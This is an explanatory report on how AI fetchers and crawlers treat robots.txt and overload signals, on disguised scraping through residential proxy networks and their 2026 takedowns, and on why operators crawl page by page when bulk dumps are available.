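Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, requested robots.txt before its first page. It then used those rules for about an hour before checking the file again, so a site that adds a ban during an overload may have to wait that long for it to take effect. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file. Chen and colleagues saw no request for it from xAI, the company behind the Grok assistant, but they could have missed one. They could not put a label in the address of robots.txt, and xAI's fetcher uses browser names, so they could not have distinguished its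 request from any other visitor's.

Tests of ten consumer apps gave less clear results. One app definitely requested robots.txt before its first page, and five did not. It was unclear whether two others did, and the remaining two fetched no page.

The tests show that Claude-User checks robots.txt, but not whether it obeys the file, because robots.txt on both test servers allowed every crawler everywhere. Anthropic's promise that it will obey is separate evidence. The result for OpenAI's ChatGPT-User is more conclusive, because a fetcher that never requests the rules is unlikely to follow them. It could do so only if OpenAI gave it a copy collected by another of the company's crawlers, and OpenAI does not claim that ChatGPT-User follows the file.

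To test how crawlers respond to overload, Chen and colleagues had their servers return a 503 or 429 error with a Retry-After header of ten seconds. The table shows how many requests the servers received for one question.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal page (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 503, wait ten seconds | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 429, wait ten seconds | 1 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Connection dropped | 3–5 | 1–3 | 6–8 |

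No service waited the ten seconds set by Retry-After and then tried again, so in that sense none obeyed it, but they affected the server differently. Anthropic's fetcher gave up after one request, which puts less load on an overloaded site than waiting and retrying would. OpenAI's also stopped after one request when it got a 429, but after a 503 it retried before the ten seconds were over. xAI's sent its usual batch of simultaneous requests.

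### Whether a fetch for one person is crawling

AI companies mostly promise that their training and search crawlers obey robots.txt, but their policies differ on user-triggered fetches. OpenAI makes an exception for ChatGPT-User on the grounds that a person starts each request. Anthropic's policy has no such exception, and xAI's documentation does not cover user-triggered fetches. According to Cui and colleagues, the AI search company Perplexity says its indexing crawler follows robots.txt but its user-triggered fetcher does not.

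The next table compares these policies with the tests by Liu and colleagues (2024–25), Cui and colleagues (March 2025) and Chen and colleagues (autumn 2026).

| Crawler or fetcher | Stated policy on robots.txt | Behaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | Obeys | Obeyed a ban |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | Obeys | Obeyed a ban |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | None found | Read the file, ignored the ban |
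| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, user-triggered) | Rules may not apply | Obeyed in November 2024, fetched a banned page in March 2025, did not request the file in autumn 2026 |
| Claude-User (Anthropic, user-triggered) | Obeys | Requested the file in autumn 2026, met no ban |
| xAI's fetcher (user-triggered) | None found | No request for the file seen |

ChatGPT-User appears to have stopped following robots.txt months before OpenAI withdrew its promise to follow it in December 2025. The evidence that it stopped that early is thin, since it rests on a few visits to test sites. But site owners who relied on OpenAI's documentation during 2025 may have been trusting a promise that the company was no longer keeping.

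OpenAI's argument has some support in the robots.txt standard, which defines crawlers as automated clients and, as Chen and colleagues point out, does not mention fetches that a user triggers. Nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt before it opens a page. When a person gives an assistant an address and asks for a summary, the assistant is doing the browser's job, and it would be strange for the site to accept the person's visit but refuse their tool. For people who cannot read the page's language or have trouble reading a screen, the tool may be the only practical way to use the page.

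A server does the same work to build a page whoever requests it, so obeying a ban on AI fetching reduces load only if the page wouldn't have been requested anyway. When an assistant refuses to fetch a page that a person has already chosen, the person can open it in a browser, which will probably take the server at least as much work.

Most assistant traffic may not come from people requesting a specific page. When someone asks a general question, the assistant decides what to read. Chen and colleagues cite measurements in which one question to ChatGPT or Claude could set off 10 to 40 fetches. Few people would open 40 pages to answer one question, so nearly all of those requests are additional to what a person would have made. The assistant is choosing and fetching pages automatically, which is much closer to what a crawler does.

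The assistants also reuse stored pages for other customers, which counts against the claim that each fetch is made for a single user, since a browser's private cache serves one person. In Chen's tests, OpenAI's service kept using a stored page for about half an hour, and Anthropic's and xAI's did so for a day or more. This sharing reduces the server's work on popular articles, but when a page is rarely read, no other customer reuses the stored copy, and the server has to build the full page for each question.

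The comparison with a browser does not excuse ignoring a report of overload, whether or not it excuses ignoring bans. A browser that receives a 503 shows the error to the user, who decides whether to try again. An assistant that sends three or four requests within ten seconds is retrying without asking the user. In Chen's tests, none of the three companies' API fetchers sent back an ETag or a date, as a browser would to avoid downloading an unchanged page again.

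A reasonable rule would let an assistant open an address that its user supplied, as a browser would, but require it to follow robots.txt for any page it picks itself. In both cases it would obey any instruction from the server to wait. This is technically feasible because the assistant's software can identify which addresses came from the user. Both kinds of request reach the site under the same name, so the site would have to trust the company to follow the rule.

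### Crawlers that do not give their names

Kim and colleagues could score only bots they could recognise, and for their main results they relied on bots' self-reported names. Liu and colleagues also checked network addresses against those that companies publish. Neither method can identify a crawler that claims to be Chrome and comes from an unfamiliar address, and the operators most willing to break the rules have the most reason to disguise their crawlers this way. For instance, xAI's fetcher would not appear under xAI's name in such a study, however often it visited.

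Studies of crawlers that identify themselves probably overstate compliance, because an operator that hides its crawler can break the rules without being embarrassed by the results. For example, if named crawlers sent 60 percent of a site's automated traffic and obeyed its rules 80 percent of the time, while the rest hid their identity and obeyed no rules, a study of named crawlers would find 80 percent compliance, but the rate across all the site's automated traffic would be 48 percent. Nobody knows the real shares.

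Impostors can make a crawler look less compliant than it is. If another scraper calls itself GPTBot and ignores a ban, the log shows a violation by GPTBot. OpenAI publishes its crawlers' IP addresses, so researchers can exclude impostors. When Liu and colleagues ran their study, ByteDance published no addresses for Bytespider, so the researchers had to rely on other people's reports of which ones it used. The finding that Bytespider broke the rules is therefore a little less certain than the findings that GPTBot followed them.

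Seiden and colleagues traced crawlers without relying on the names they declare. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and varied the details for each visitor, so that one crawler might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later they asked chatbots about Alice. A chatbot that answered "Los Angeles" must have got its information, directly or indirectly, from the crawler that had seen that version. Of the 18 chatbots they tested, many had fetchers that posed as ordinary browsers, and some of these fetchers switched between several browser names.

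They then took ten of the sites offline and put a complete robots.txt ban on the other ten. One and two weeks later, chatbots were still returning text from both groups if a search engine or the chatbot's own service had indexed it earlier. Offline sites can't serve pages, so the answers about them must have come from stored copies. The same may be true of many answers about the banned sites. A chatbot's knowledge of a page is therefore poor evidence that its crawler recently broke the site's rules.

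Both this method and Chen's labelled addresses depend on asking an assistant a question and observing what happens. Nobody outside an AI company can trigger a training crawl that way. There is currently no comparable test of whether a training crawler that conceals its identity reads robots.txt, let alone obeys it. The next section covers these crawlers.

### Obedient crawlers on sites without rules

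A crawler can also follow every published rule and still overload a site, because many sites publish no rule that would stop it. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that 467 of 569 startup websites surveyed on October 7, 2026 did not mention any AI crawler in robots.txt. Cui and colleagues found that about 7 percent of 582,281 robots.txt files collected in April 2024 named at least one of 18 AI-related bots. Some of the remaining sites may have a general rule that covers all crawlers, and many startups want AI search engines to find them. But a site owner who names no AI crawler has not necessarily considered the load and accepted it.

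Some site owners have never heard of robots.txt, and others cannot change it. In Liu's survey of 203 professional artists, 59 percent had never heard of the file. Of the eight hosting services that artists in a wider sample used most, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly. Squarespace offered a simple switch that adds a ban on AI crawlers, and 17 percent of the artists using Squarespace had turned it on.

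Site owners who write rules sometimes get them wrong. Cui and colleagues found 74 sites that used `Disallow: *` where they needed `Disallow: /`. Commonly used software interprets the mistaken line as permission to fetch everything. The rule for GPTBot on weather.com contained this error, so a crawler that interpreted the file the same way would have copied pages the owner meant to block.

Some correctly written rules do not reduce traffic either. A site can ban Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended in robots.txt, but no crawler uses those names. Like the training signal of October 2026, a ban on them restricts only how Google and Apple use a page, and Googlebot and Applebot still visit for the search index.

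Crawlers can together overload a site even if it allows all of them and none breaks its rules. Suppose that five companies' crawlers each request ten uncached pages a second from the small site that can build 40 pages a second. Each crawler alone would use a quarter of the site's capacity, which the crawler's operator might consider moderate. Together they request 50 pages a second, so the backlog grows by ten every second. The operators cannot see one another's traffic. Unless the server reports the overload and they heed the report, their only sign of trouble is that pages arrive more slowly.

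## Who sends the traffic that hides its origin

LWN.net is a small news site about Linux, the free operating system, with an archive of more than 750,000 articles, comments and security notices. In early 2025 its editor, Jonathan Corbet, noticed that somebody was fetching the site's pages in sorted order, as a crawler would, but that every request came from a different IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. *Fighting the AI scraperbot scourge* (Corbet, 2025) reported that such traffic came from millions of IP addresses worldwide, and that none of them sent more than two or three requests in a week. Most of the crawlers never read robots.txt, and they identified themselves as ordinary browsers.

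On a site with 750,000 pages, a visitor choosing what to read would almost never pick the page that follows the previous visitor's on a sorted list. Each run of consecutive pages must therefore have come from one program using a great many connections.

The surges have grown since then. At the start of 2025, Corbet complained of bots that arrived from hundreds of addresses at once. In January 2026, one surge came from tens of thousands of addresses. Another that month passed 800,000 within a few hours and reached nearly 1.2 million in a day by Corbet's count, and LWN locked out some real readers while it adjusted its defences. In mid-2026 Corbet counted 1.3 million addresses within a couple of hours, though this time the server held up reasonably well. Even one request from each address would average about 180 a second. LWN's *An update on the scraper situation*, published in July 2026, describes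 a problem that is still growing and an open web that is getting harder to maintain.

*Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) describes a similar case at git.kernel.org, which publishes the Linux source code. The crawlers' operators changed methods after each block, so they knew the site didn't want their visits. At first the crawlers gave their own names, and the site blocked them by name. The operators switched to browser names, so the site blocked their IP addresses. They then spread the requests over whole ranges of addresses at cloud companies, and the site blocked the ranges. After that, requests began to arrive from millions of home and mobile connections, each of which sent four or five and never came back.

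### Why counting requests per address fails

If a crawler sends three requests a day from each of a million addresses, it makes three million requests a day, or about 35 a second. That would take up most of the capacity of a small site that can build 40 pages a second. Yet no single address looks unusual, and even a limit of ten pages a day per address would not block any of the requests. To hold the crawler to a tenth of the site's capacity, the site would have to limit each address to one page every three days, which hardly any reader would accept.

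Sites can also count requests by group of addresses. Corbet got some relief in 2025 by treating every block of 256 neighbouring addresses as a single visitor. This catches an operator who has rented a block of addresses from one company, but does much less against traffic sent through home connections.

The most detailed measurements come from Qurium, a foundation that hosts websites for independent media. On May 14, 2026, a crawler hit the website of one of its clients, Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism (ARIJ), a nonprofit in Jordan. Qurium's *Opaque Scrapers Hiding in the Crowd* counts 3,593,003 requests from 1,340,761 addresses in just over 23 hours, an average of 2.7 per address. The addresses fell into 368,362 blocks of the kind Corbet used, and the average block sent fewer than ten requests in that time, a number one interested reader could easily send.

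Permanently blocking each address after its first visit would not have helped ARIJ much either. Qurium grouped the requests into about 1.75 million visits, which came from 1.34 million addresses. Blocking could not have stopped each address's first visit, so it would have prevented only the remaining 23 percent of visits. It would also have blocked 1.34 million connections, many of them in homes where someone may later want to read ARIJ's work.

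Blocking by country or internet provider is no better, because the requests came from more than 7,300 networks and almost every country. Corbet similarly points out that if LWN gets a single request for an article from 2010, it can't tell whether a person followed a link to it.

### How a crawler gets a million home connections

Residential proxy networks rent out connections like these. Their customers need no access to the homes and usually don't know whose they are. A request travels roughly like this:

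1. The customer asks the proxy company for a web page.
2. The company passes the request to a relay server, which picks one of the thousands of home devices connected to it.
3. The device requests the page from the website, as though someone in the house wanted it.
4. The website sends the page to the device, which passes it back to the customer.

The next request can go through a different home, perhaps on another continent. The website sees only the home's IP address.

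For this to work, the company needs software running on millions of devices. One way to get it there is to pay app developers a small amount per installation to include a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made component, in their apps. Krebs on Security (2026), a site run by the reporter Brian Krebs, lists free VPNs, screensavers, PDF viewers and break reminders among the apps that contain these kits. Smart TVs are especially useful because they are always plugged in. According to The Web Scraping Insider, a newsletter for the scraping trade, the proxy-tracking company Spur examined 6,038 apps for LG and Samsung televisions and found proxy kits in 2,058 of them, about a third. Amazon prohibits such apps on its TV platform, and Roku reportedly does too.

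The other main source is cheap Android boxes that stream pirated television. Many come with the proxy software installed or require it before they will play anything. Security researchers call several of the networks behind commercial proxy services botnets, meaning networks of devices that somebody controls without their owners' knowledge.

How much the owners know varies. Bright Data, which advertises more than 400 million home addresses, asks for permission on screen before its kit runs. The Hacker News' *Free Apps Are Turning Smart TVs Into Web-Scraping Proxies for AI* (2026) reports that the company says over 150 million of its addresses come from people who consented. Critics doubt that a viewer who clicks through a prompt with a TV remote understands that strangers will use the connection, and a child can accept for the whole household. The Web Scraping Insider calls "ethically sourced"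 an empty term in most cases, because almost no provider will show which apps its addresses come from.

At the other end is Popa, a kit that researchers tie to the proxy service NetNut. Qurium installed TV apps containing Popa and found that most never meaningfully asked for consent. The proxy-tracking company Synthient analysed more than 20 publishers of apps with the kit and saw none of them ask. In *Popa From Sourcing to Distribution*, Synthient says it is highly confident that Popa and NetNut share infrastructure. NetNut's parent company, Alarum Technologies, disputed the findings in June and rejected the word "botnet". It said NetNut checks its customers and emphasises consent. A NetNut vice president whose former company created Popa said that company had sold the kit years before and that NetNut did not operate the network.

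Nobody knows exactly how many devices such a network has. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, saw 1.5 to 2.5 million Popa addresses a day. Nokia's researchers saw 750,000 addresses in a day on 26 of at least 359 relay servers. If the other relays were equally busy and served different homes, the total would be about ten million.

The business is large and operates mostly in the open. Alarum's shares trade on the Nasdaq, and its revenue grew 64 percent in the first quarter of 2026, to $11.7 million. Oxylabs, a Lithuanian rival, relaunched as Source in October 2026 after an investment that reportedly valued it at $3.6 billion. Resellers sell the big companies' connections under other brands. Spur found that anyone who knew where to look could use a throwaway email address and $5 in cryptocurrency to buy NetNut's connections from a reseller.

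### Three takedowns in 2026

Google, working with other companies and in one case the FBI, acted against three of these networks during 2026.

| Date | Network | Reported size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | IPIDEA, a proxy provider based in China | Nearly 10 million devices a day | Google took legal action to seize control domains and blocked apps that contained the kits |
| July | NetNut and Popa | At least 2 million devices | The FBI seized hundreds of domains; Google disabled accounts and apps |
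| November | XCPE | 1.3 million TV boxes | Google took down the manufacturer's control servers and cut ties with it |

The July action had the most visible effect. Qurium, which monitored the Popa network throughout, estimates in *#Op NutCracker* (2026) that 60 percent of the infected devices were cut off within a day. On July 4 Alarum announced that it would pause traffic for several days, and soon after, the Popa devices that Qurium was tracking stopped relaying. Alarum said it would cooperate with the investigation.

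XCPE differed in that the company that made the boxes had installed the malware. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, identifies the company as Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, and reports that its boxes routinely downloaded proxy kits from several services, including NetNut and Honeygain, which Oxylabs owns. Oxylabs did not answer Krebs's request for comment. One box could therefore supply several competing proxy brands, and a site that blocked one brand's addresses might also block some of another's.

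That overlap also helps the networks recover. After the IPIDEA action, Google (2026) found that an operator who loses devices starts buying capacity from competitors, in effect becoming a reseller. Its customers may notice little change. Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, said that NetNut became much more popular after IPIDEA's takedown, so some of the business moved there. Google concluded that lasting disruption would require action against several connected providers.

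A partial takedown may also leave more than enough devices for a crawl. If a network of two million devices loses 60 percent of them, the remaining 800,000 can still send 2.4 million requests at three each.

Sites' experience fits this account. Corbet wrote that the action against IPIDEA "calmed things considerably for a few months", but that the mid-2026 surge was the most intense he had seen. At the end of August, eight weeks after the FBI seized NetNut's domains, Ryabitsev wrote that swarms of requests from home connections were still hitting git.kernel.org.

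The calm after January is also some evidence that proxy networks were carrying LWN's unwanted traffic. It isn't conclusive, since surges come and go for other reasons and Corbet gives no before-and-after counts. More direct evidence comes from one of his readers, who wrote that a colleague who tracks residential proxies had seen lwn.net in data about NetNut's traffic. That report is second-hand, but it is based on data from the proxy network's side, which a site's own log does not record.

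### Who the customers are

An investigator can trace a log entry to a household and, with expert help, to the proxy network that used its connection. The customer behind the traffic may still be two or three steps further back. For example, a data broker could rent connections from a reseller, copy a million pages and sell them to an AI developer that never asks how the broker got them.

Even finding the network can be difficult. Qurium at first suspected that internet providers were sending the ARIJ traffic through their subscribers' addresses, without any software in the homes. It tested the idea on a router in its lab and found it technically possible. Less than a month later, Qurium and other researchers traced the campaign to Popa.

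People usually assume that AI companies or their suppliers pay for this traffic. Bailey and Vartanian (2026) write in *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* that AI developers send most of the surge in automated traffic to newsrooms. Corbet believes that for every well-known AI company, many others are building models in secret, but he admitted in 2025 that he had "no specific examples to point to".

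Two things support the assumption that the hidden traffic collects training data for AI models. The traffic grew while companies were racing to train models, and much of what it takes is useful mainly as text. A model developer might pay to copy 20 years of discussion about Linux or old changes to its source code, but few other businesses would. Ryabitsev argues that the older material is particularly valuable because people wrote it before AI-generated text existed.

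The content is better evidence than the timing, because cheap home connections also became plentiful in these years, as millions of infected TV boxes went on sale. Operators who would once have been blocked when crawling from a rented server could now afford to get around the block, whatever their purpose.

The proxy companies themselves encourage the assumption. Many large ones have rewritten their websites to present AI training as a main use for their networks. Include Security's *The Smart TV in Your Living Room Is a Node* (2026) explains the attraction: sites and their security companies often slow or block requests from cloud data centres, while a request from a home looks like a paying subscriber's. But this marketing shows only which customers the companies want. Krebs on Security's June report on the trade describes the marketing at length and identifies no AI developer as a buyer.

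The best direct evidence of what customers do with these connections suggests other uses. After installing the Popa apps, Qurium recorded over 10 million requests that strangers sent through its devices in a few days. *The uncomfortable truth behind 10 million Popa proxy requests* reports that the busiest destinations were advertising and affiliate-marketing systems, ticket sellers, cryptocurrency exchanges and account sign-up pages. Some customers were sending spam that impersonated Japanese parcel companies. Nearly a fifth of the requests did not go to ordinary encrypted websites. In a single week in June, Google saw 316 groups of attackers, including spies, using what it suspected were NetNut connections.

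This shows that AI scraping was not the main use of Popa by number of requests, but a crawl could be hard to spot in that data. Seventy domains received half of the requests. The other five million or so requests went to almost 500,000 domains, about ten each, which is the pattern a crawler working through many small sites would leave. The 2.7 requests that ARIJ received from an average address would be a negligible part of what a busy device relays in a day. So a crawl can overwhelm a small website while making up only a small share of the traffic on the network that carries it.

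#### Price and search scrapers

Retailers scrape one another's prices, and travel sites do the same with fares. This accounts for much of the demand for proxies, and shops appear often in Qurium's data, but it wouldn't explain the traffic to LWN, which has no prices worth collecting.

Companies that scrape search engines are a more plausible source of hidden traffic. Google sued one of them, SerpApi, in December 2025. In a passage quoted by TollBit (2026), Google accuses the company of "bombarding websites with massive networks of bots" and giving its crawlers false and changing names. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and TollBit has an interest in the subject because it offers publishers a tool for testing commercial scrapers. A company building its own search index would copy whole archives much as an AI trainer would, and it might sell the results to AI assistants. Site operators could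 not tell from their logs whether a crawler was collecting pages for a search index or for AI training.

#### AI agents

Some disguised requests come from AI agents answering people's questions. xAI's fetcher, for example, identifies itself as a browser. But an agent picks pages relevant to its task, so it would have no reason to go through LWN's archive in sorted order. Agents may well account for some of the traffic that follows no visible order.

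#### Deliberate attacks

Attackers also use home devices for denial-of-service attacks, and the same devices can relay scrapers' traffic. While LWN was under load in mid-2026, the operator of Blender Artists, a forum for 3D artists, reported up to 3.7 million requests an hour. He first suspected AI scraping but later thought it looked more like an attack. Synthient found that the people behind Kimwolf, a botnet that carried out record-breaking attacks, built it by using IPIDEA's proxies to infect other devices in the same homes.

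At LWN, the sorted sequences of requests suggest copying. At git.kernel.org, clients now complete a proof-of-work challenge for about a third of requests before receiving a page. An attacker could do that too, but it would be odd to spend computing power on a page they didn't want.

The ARIJ case is harder to judge. ARIJ investigates powerful people in a region where that is dangerous, so some people have a motive to attack it. Its director general, Rawan Damen, called the episode a targeted attack by NetNut and said the motive was still under inquiry. The site has hundreds of investigations, so 1.75 million visits are far more than anyone needs to copy them once. But the crawler averaged only 43 requests a second from 1.34 million addresses, and somebody trying to take the site down could have sent many more. A badly written crawler that kept fetching near-duplicate pages would explain both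 the high total and the low rate, but Qurium's published figures don't break visits down by page, so this remains a guess.

#### Anonymous collection for other reasons

Hiding a crawler's identity does not prove bad intent. Noble (2026) argues in *"Stealth Crawlers" Are Not a Threat to the Open Web*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that undisclosed crawlers are simply tools for collecting public data. Bailey and Vartanian point out that journalists also rely on automated collection. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal analysed more than 31,000 financial disclosures by senior US officials for a Pulitzer Prize-winning investigation. A reporter may have good reasons not to announce such a project to the agencies. However, the surges at LWN and ARIJ are much larger. ARIJ alone received over a hundred times as many requests in one day as there were disclosures in the Journal's investigation.

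#### What could identify a buyer

The disguised traffic to LWN and git.kernel.org most likely comes from someone gathering text for AI, because the crawlers copy systematically and the material has few other uses. This is an inference, and it does not identify the company responsible. For ARIJ, the evidence does not favour any one explanation by much.

A proxy company's billing records would be far better evidence of who sent the traffic than a website's log. NetNut said it checked its customers, and Alarum has promised to help investigators, so such records may exist for NetNut's direct customers. They would be less useful for purchases through resellers, many of whom ask for no identification.

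Researchers could also show each visitor slightly different facts, as Seiden and colleagues did. If a new model repeated a detail that a site had shown only to visitors from home connections during a surge, the model's developer must have obtained the text from that crawl, directly or through a supplier. The researchers would have to make sure that no search engine had seen the same version, and they might wait a year for a model trained on it.

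## Why operators use one generic spider instead of bulk downloads

Much of the traffic that overloads websites comes from crawlers copying material that the sites already offer as a bulk download, or dump. Wikipedia is the best-known example. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote that "there's really no excuse for crawling Wikipedia" because it offers so many ways to download everything at once.

Smaller projects have the same complaint. SQLite is a database program that runs inside most phones and web browsers. Its developers keep the source code in Fossil, a system that stores every past version, and anyone can copy ("clone") the whole repository with one command. In August 2025 a crawler began requesting about a million pages a day from the repository's website, using almost as many IP addresses. In the forum thread *Distributed robot attack against the SQLite website* (drh, 2025), SQLite's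 creator Richard Hipp, who posts as drh, complained that the culprit "could just clone the whole SQLite source repository". Many of the pages showed the differences between two versions, which the server has to compute. Hipp estimated that each takes 250 milliseconds. At that rate, a million a day would take about 69 of the 96 hours of processor time available daily on the site's one four-processor machine, or about 72 percent.

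MusicBrainz, an open encyclopedia of recorded music, offers its whole dataset as one download. MetaBrainz's *MusicBrainz Server update, 2025-12-16* (2025) accuses AI companies of loading the site one page at a time instead, which it says would take hundreds of years. OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, publishes all its data as the "planet file", and the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *API Usage policy* tells large users of its editing interface to use that file instead. Scrapers still load the web pages for individual points, roads and groups of objects, according to Kazazi's *Operations/Minutes/2026-03-05* (2026), the draft minutes of a meeting of the project's system administrators. heise's *OpenStreetMap is concerned* reports that one such campaign used 100,000 IP addresses in a week.

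### What the operator pays and what the site pays

Suppose an operator wants everything on one site that offers a dump. Its choice involves three amounts:

- *a*, the cost of writing and maintaining code for that site's dump
- *c*, what the operator pays to crawl the site page by page
- *h*, what the crawl costs the site and its readers in computing, staff time and slow pages

The operator saves money by writing the code only if *a* < *c*. The operator, the site and its readers together save money whenever *a* < *c* + *h*. In between, when

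*c* < *a* < *c* + *h*,

the operator crawls even though the dump would be cheaper overall. (Sending the dump also costs both sides something, but little enough to leave out.)

Crawling a site with one million pages of 100 kilobytes each transfers 100 gigabytes. An operator that uses residential proxies pays by the gigabyte. Proxyway's *Proxy Market Research 2026*, a yearly survey of the trade, reports a median price of $3.00 a gigabyte for customers who buy 50 gigabytes and $2.25 for those who buy 500. At $3, the crawl costs $300. If an engineer needs 30 hours at $100 an hour to write code that downloads the site's dump, reads it and converts it into the form the operator uses, that work costs $3,000, ten times as much as the crawl.

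Proxy prices vary widely, but few would lead an operator to choose bulk downloads over a generic spider. Karatas's *Proxy Cost Calculator* gave a typical range of $1 to $15 a gigabyte in October 2026, while Proxyway found sellers of botnet connections charging as little as $0.15. An operator that rents ordinary servers and uses no proxies pays even less. *Crawling a billion web pages in just over 24 hours, in 2025* (Chan, 2025) describes fetching 1.005 billion pages in 25.5 hours with 12 rented machines, for $462.

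| How the requests travel | Cost of crawling a million pages |
|---|---|
| Rented servers, no proxies | $0.46 |
| Proxies, cheapest grey-market price | $15 |
| Proxies, median price at 50 GB | $300 |
| Proxies, top of the typical range | $1,500 |

The proxy rows assume 100 kilobytes a page, but servers usually compress pages before sending them, so the real bills could be much lower. Chan's figure leaves out his own time, his test runs and long-term storage, and his crawler did not run the JavaScript that some pages need. Even so, crawling has become cheaper. In 2012, Nielsen paid just under $580 to crawl 250 million pages (*how to crawl a quarter billion webpages in 40 hours*), or about $2.32 a million, five times Chan's cost. Proxy rates fell by up to 75 percent between 2023 and 2025, then steadied, so a crawl that costs $300 now might have cost as much as $1,200 three years ago.

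The table also shows that when a site blocks data centres and pushes an operator onto home connections, the operator's cost rises from under a dollar to perhaps $300, which is still a tenth of the price of the code.

### The part of the cost that falls on the site

The site's costs are harder to estimate. Staff time often costs more than machine time, since a server like SQLite's rents for a modest monthly fee. *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (DeVault, 2025) reports that SourceHut, a code-hosting company, had dozens of brief outages a week in early 2025, and that its founder spent 20 to 100 percent of each week holding off crawlers. At $50 an hour and 40 hours a week, that time costs $400 to $2,000 a week, not counting the delayed projects or the real users whom the defences turned away. Many crawlers contributed to that cost, and nobody can say how much each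 one caused.

In the example, crawling a million pages costs the operator $300, and the code for the bulk download would cost it $3,000. If the crawl also costs the site and its readers $500, the total is $800, so crawling is cheaper overall. If it costs them $5,000, the total is $5,300, and the code would have saved $2,300. The operator crawls in both cases because it pays $300 instead of $3,000.

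The site's $5,000 is an external cost that the crawler's operator doesn't pay, so an engineer who compares two budgets and picks the smaller one never sees it. The operator need not be malicious or even know that the site is struggling.

Repeated crawls make the gap easier to see, because the operator pays for the code once and for the crawl every time. If each crawl costs the site $500, the combined savings to the site and the operator exceed the cost of the code at the fourth crawl (4 × $800 = $3,200). The operator's own savings don't exceed it until the eleventh (11 × $300 = $3,300). An operator with Chan's costs would have to crawl the site more than 6,500 times to come out ahead.

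The same incentive can also make bulk downloads harmful. DeVault recalls that around 2023 Google's mirror for the Go programming language, which keeps copies of Go packages, was repeatedly cloning every Go project on SourceHut, downloading terabytes a day. He believes Google's engineers found this cheaper than recording what they had already fetched. Cloning, as in the SQLite example, is considerate only if the operator keeps the copy.

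### Ten thousand sites with ten thousand formats

An operator that collects text for AI training wants pages from a very large number of sites, most of which offer no bulk download. It therefore needs a generic spider even if it uses Wikipedia's dumps. Once the spider exists, adding a site takes no work beyond fetching its pages.

Suppose the operator wants 10,000 sites with 10,000 pages each. At 100 kilobytes a page and $3 a gigabyte, the proxy bill is $3 a site, or $30,000 for all of them. Writing separate code for each site, at $3,000 a site, would cost $30 million. A site would need ten million pages for one crawl to cost as much as the code. English Wikipedia, with about seven million articles, would cost $2,100 to crawl once, so the code would save money only from the second crawl.

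Someone also has to learn that the dump exists before writing the code. Large crawlers choose most of their sites automatically. Linkup's *How we crawl the web for AI search*, a company's description of its own crawler, explains that the crawler ranks sites it has never visited by how many trusted pages link to them. Nobody has read the download page of such a site. Checking 10,000 sites for ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours, about $167,000 at the engineer's rate, to find perhaps a handful of dumps. The robots.txt standard has no line that a site could use to point crawlers to a file with the same content.

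Slatian (2024), in the Fossil user forum thread *Helping friendly robots*, was building a search index and asked how to keep the crawler out of pages on SQLite's site that take a lot of computation. Stephan Beal, replying for Fossil's developers, explained why they did not want crawlers there at all. The source repository is about 490 megabytes, but a crawler that fetches every stored item separately downloads at least 11 gigabytes before it reaches any pages that Fossil computes on request. He advised cloning the repository and crawling the copy. Another user suggested building a private copy of the documentation, but admitted that this worked for "one specific site". Slatian replied that such a workaround "solves the problem for me only" and asked for a reliable way to recognise a Fossil site automatically.

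Thousands of sites run the same few programs, such as Fossil or Wikipedia's MediaWiki, so operators could write one importer for each program instead of one for each site. A $3,000 importer that worked for 1,000 sites would cost $3 a site, the same as the crawl in the example. But each of those sites would have to publish its dump in the same place and format, and the crawler would have to recognise the program.

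Kagi, a search company funded by its subscribers, writes special code for a site when the benefit justifies the work. Altran's *crawling 100m pages at kagi* reports that Kagi downloads the whole English Wikipedia through Wikimedia's feed for companies instead of crawling it, because Wikipedia matters so much to search results. Kagi crawls most other sites. Network faults cut off the long Wikipedia download, so the engineers also had to fetch it in pieces and add retries. This is what the model predicts for a company that watches its costs and needs fresh copies of one enormous site.

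AI coding tools may make importers cheaper to write. If a tool could write and test one for $50, the operator that pays $300 for proxies would save $250 on the first crawl. The operator paying 46 cents would still crawl. Someone would also have to tell the tool that the dump exists. The same tools make crude scrapers cheaper to write too.

### What the dumps leave out

Sometimes a dump does not contain what the operator wants. Wikipedia's standard text dump holds articles in the markup that editors type. When an editor writes `{{convert|5|km|mi}}`, the page shows "5 kilometres (3.1 mi)", but the dump has only the instruction. Expanding such instructions requires MediaWiki and thousands of templates written by Wikipedia's editors. A spider gets the finished text in HTML, the same format it gets from every other site, so the operator's existing code can extract it.

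A commenter in *Crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, an online discussion of Wikimedia's figures, had tried to use a dump about a year earlier to study the links between articles. The commenter found it unclear which files to download, and the database programs they tried failed on the enormous scripts. This is only one person's experience, but that person had found the dump and wanted to use it.

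Other projects' files are convenient mainly for specialists. OpenStreetMap offers its planet file in a compact format called PBF and in a bulkier text format, and its wiki warns people not to download the file with a web browser. Map-making programs can read PBF, but a program that collects text from web pages cannot. The file also contains mostly coordinates and labels, which look nothing like a web page.

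Willison was right about article text, but Wikimedia's complaint covers much more. Wikipedia's text dumps contain no pictures or video, so his advice would not have reduced the image scraping that Mueller and colleagues blame for most of the growth in Wikimedia's multimedia traffic. Some crawlers also go through Wikimedia's bug tracker and code review pages, and the article dumps would not help them either.

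Dumps also go out of date. A search engine needs this morning's version of an article about an election, but a company training a language model can usually manage with last month's. Slow crawls go out of date too. If an operator spreads a full crawl evenly over 30 days, the copies are 15 days old on average when the crawl ends, about as old as a monthly dump midway between releases.

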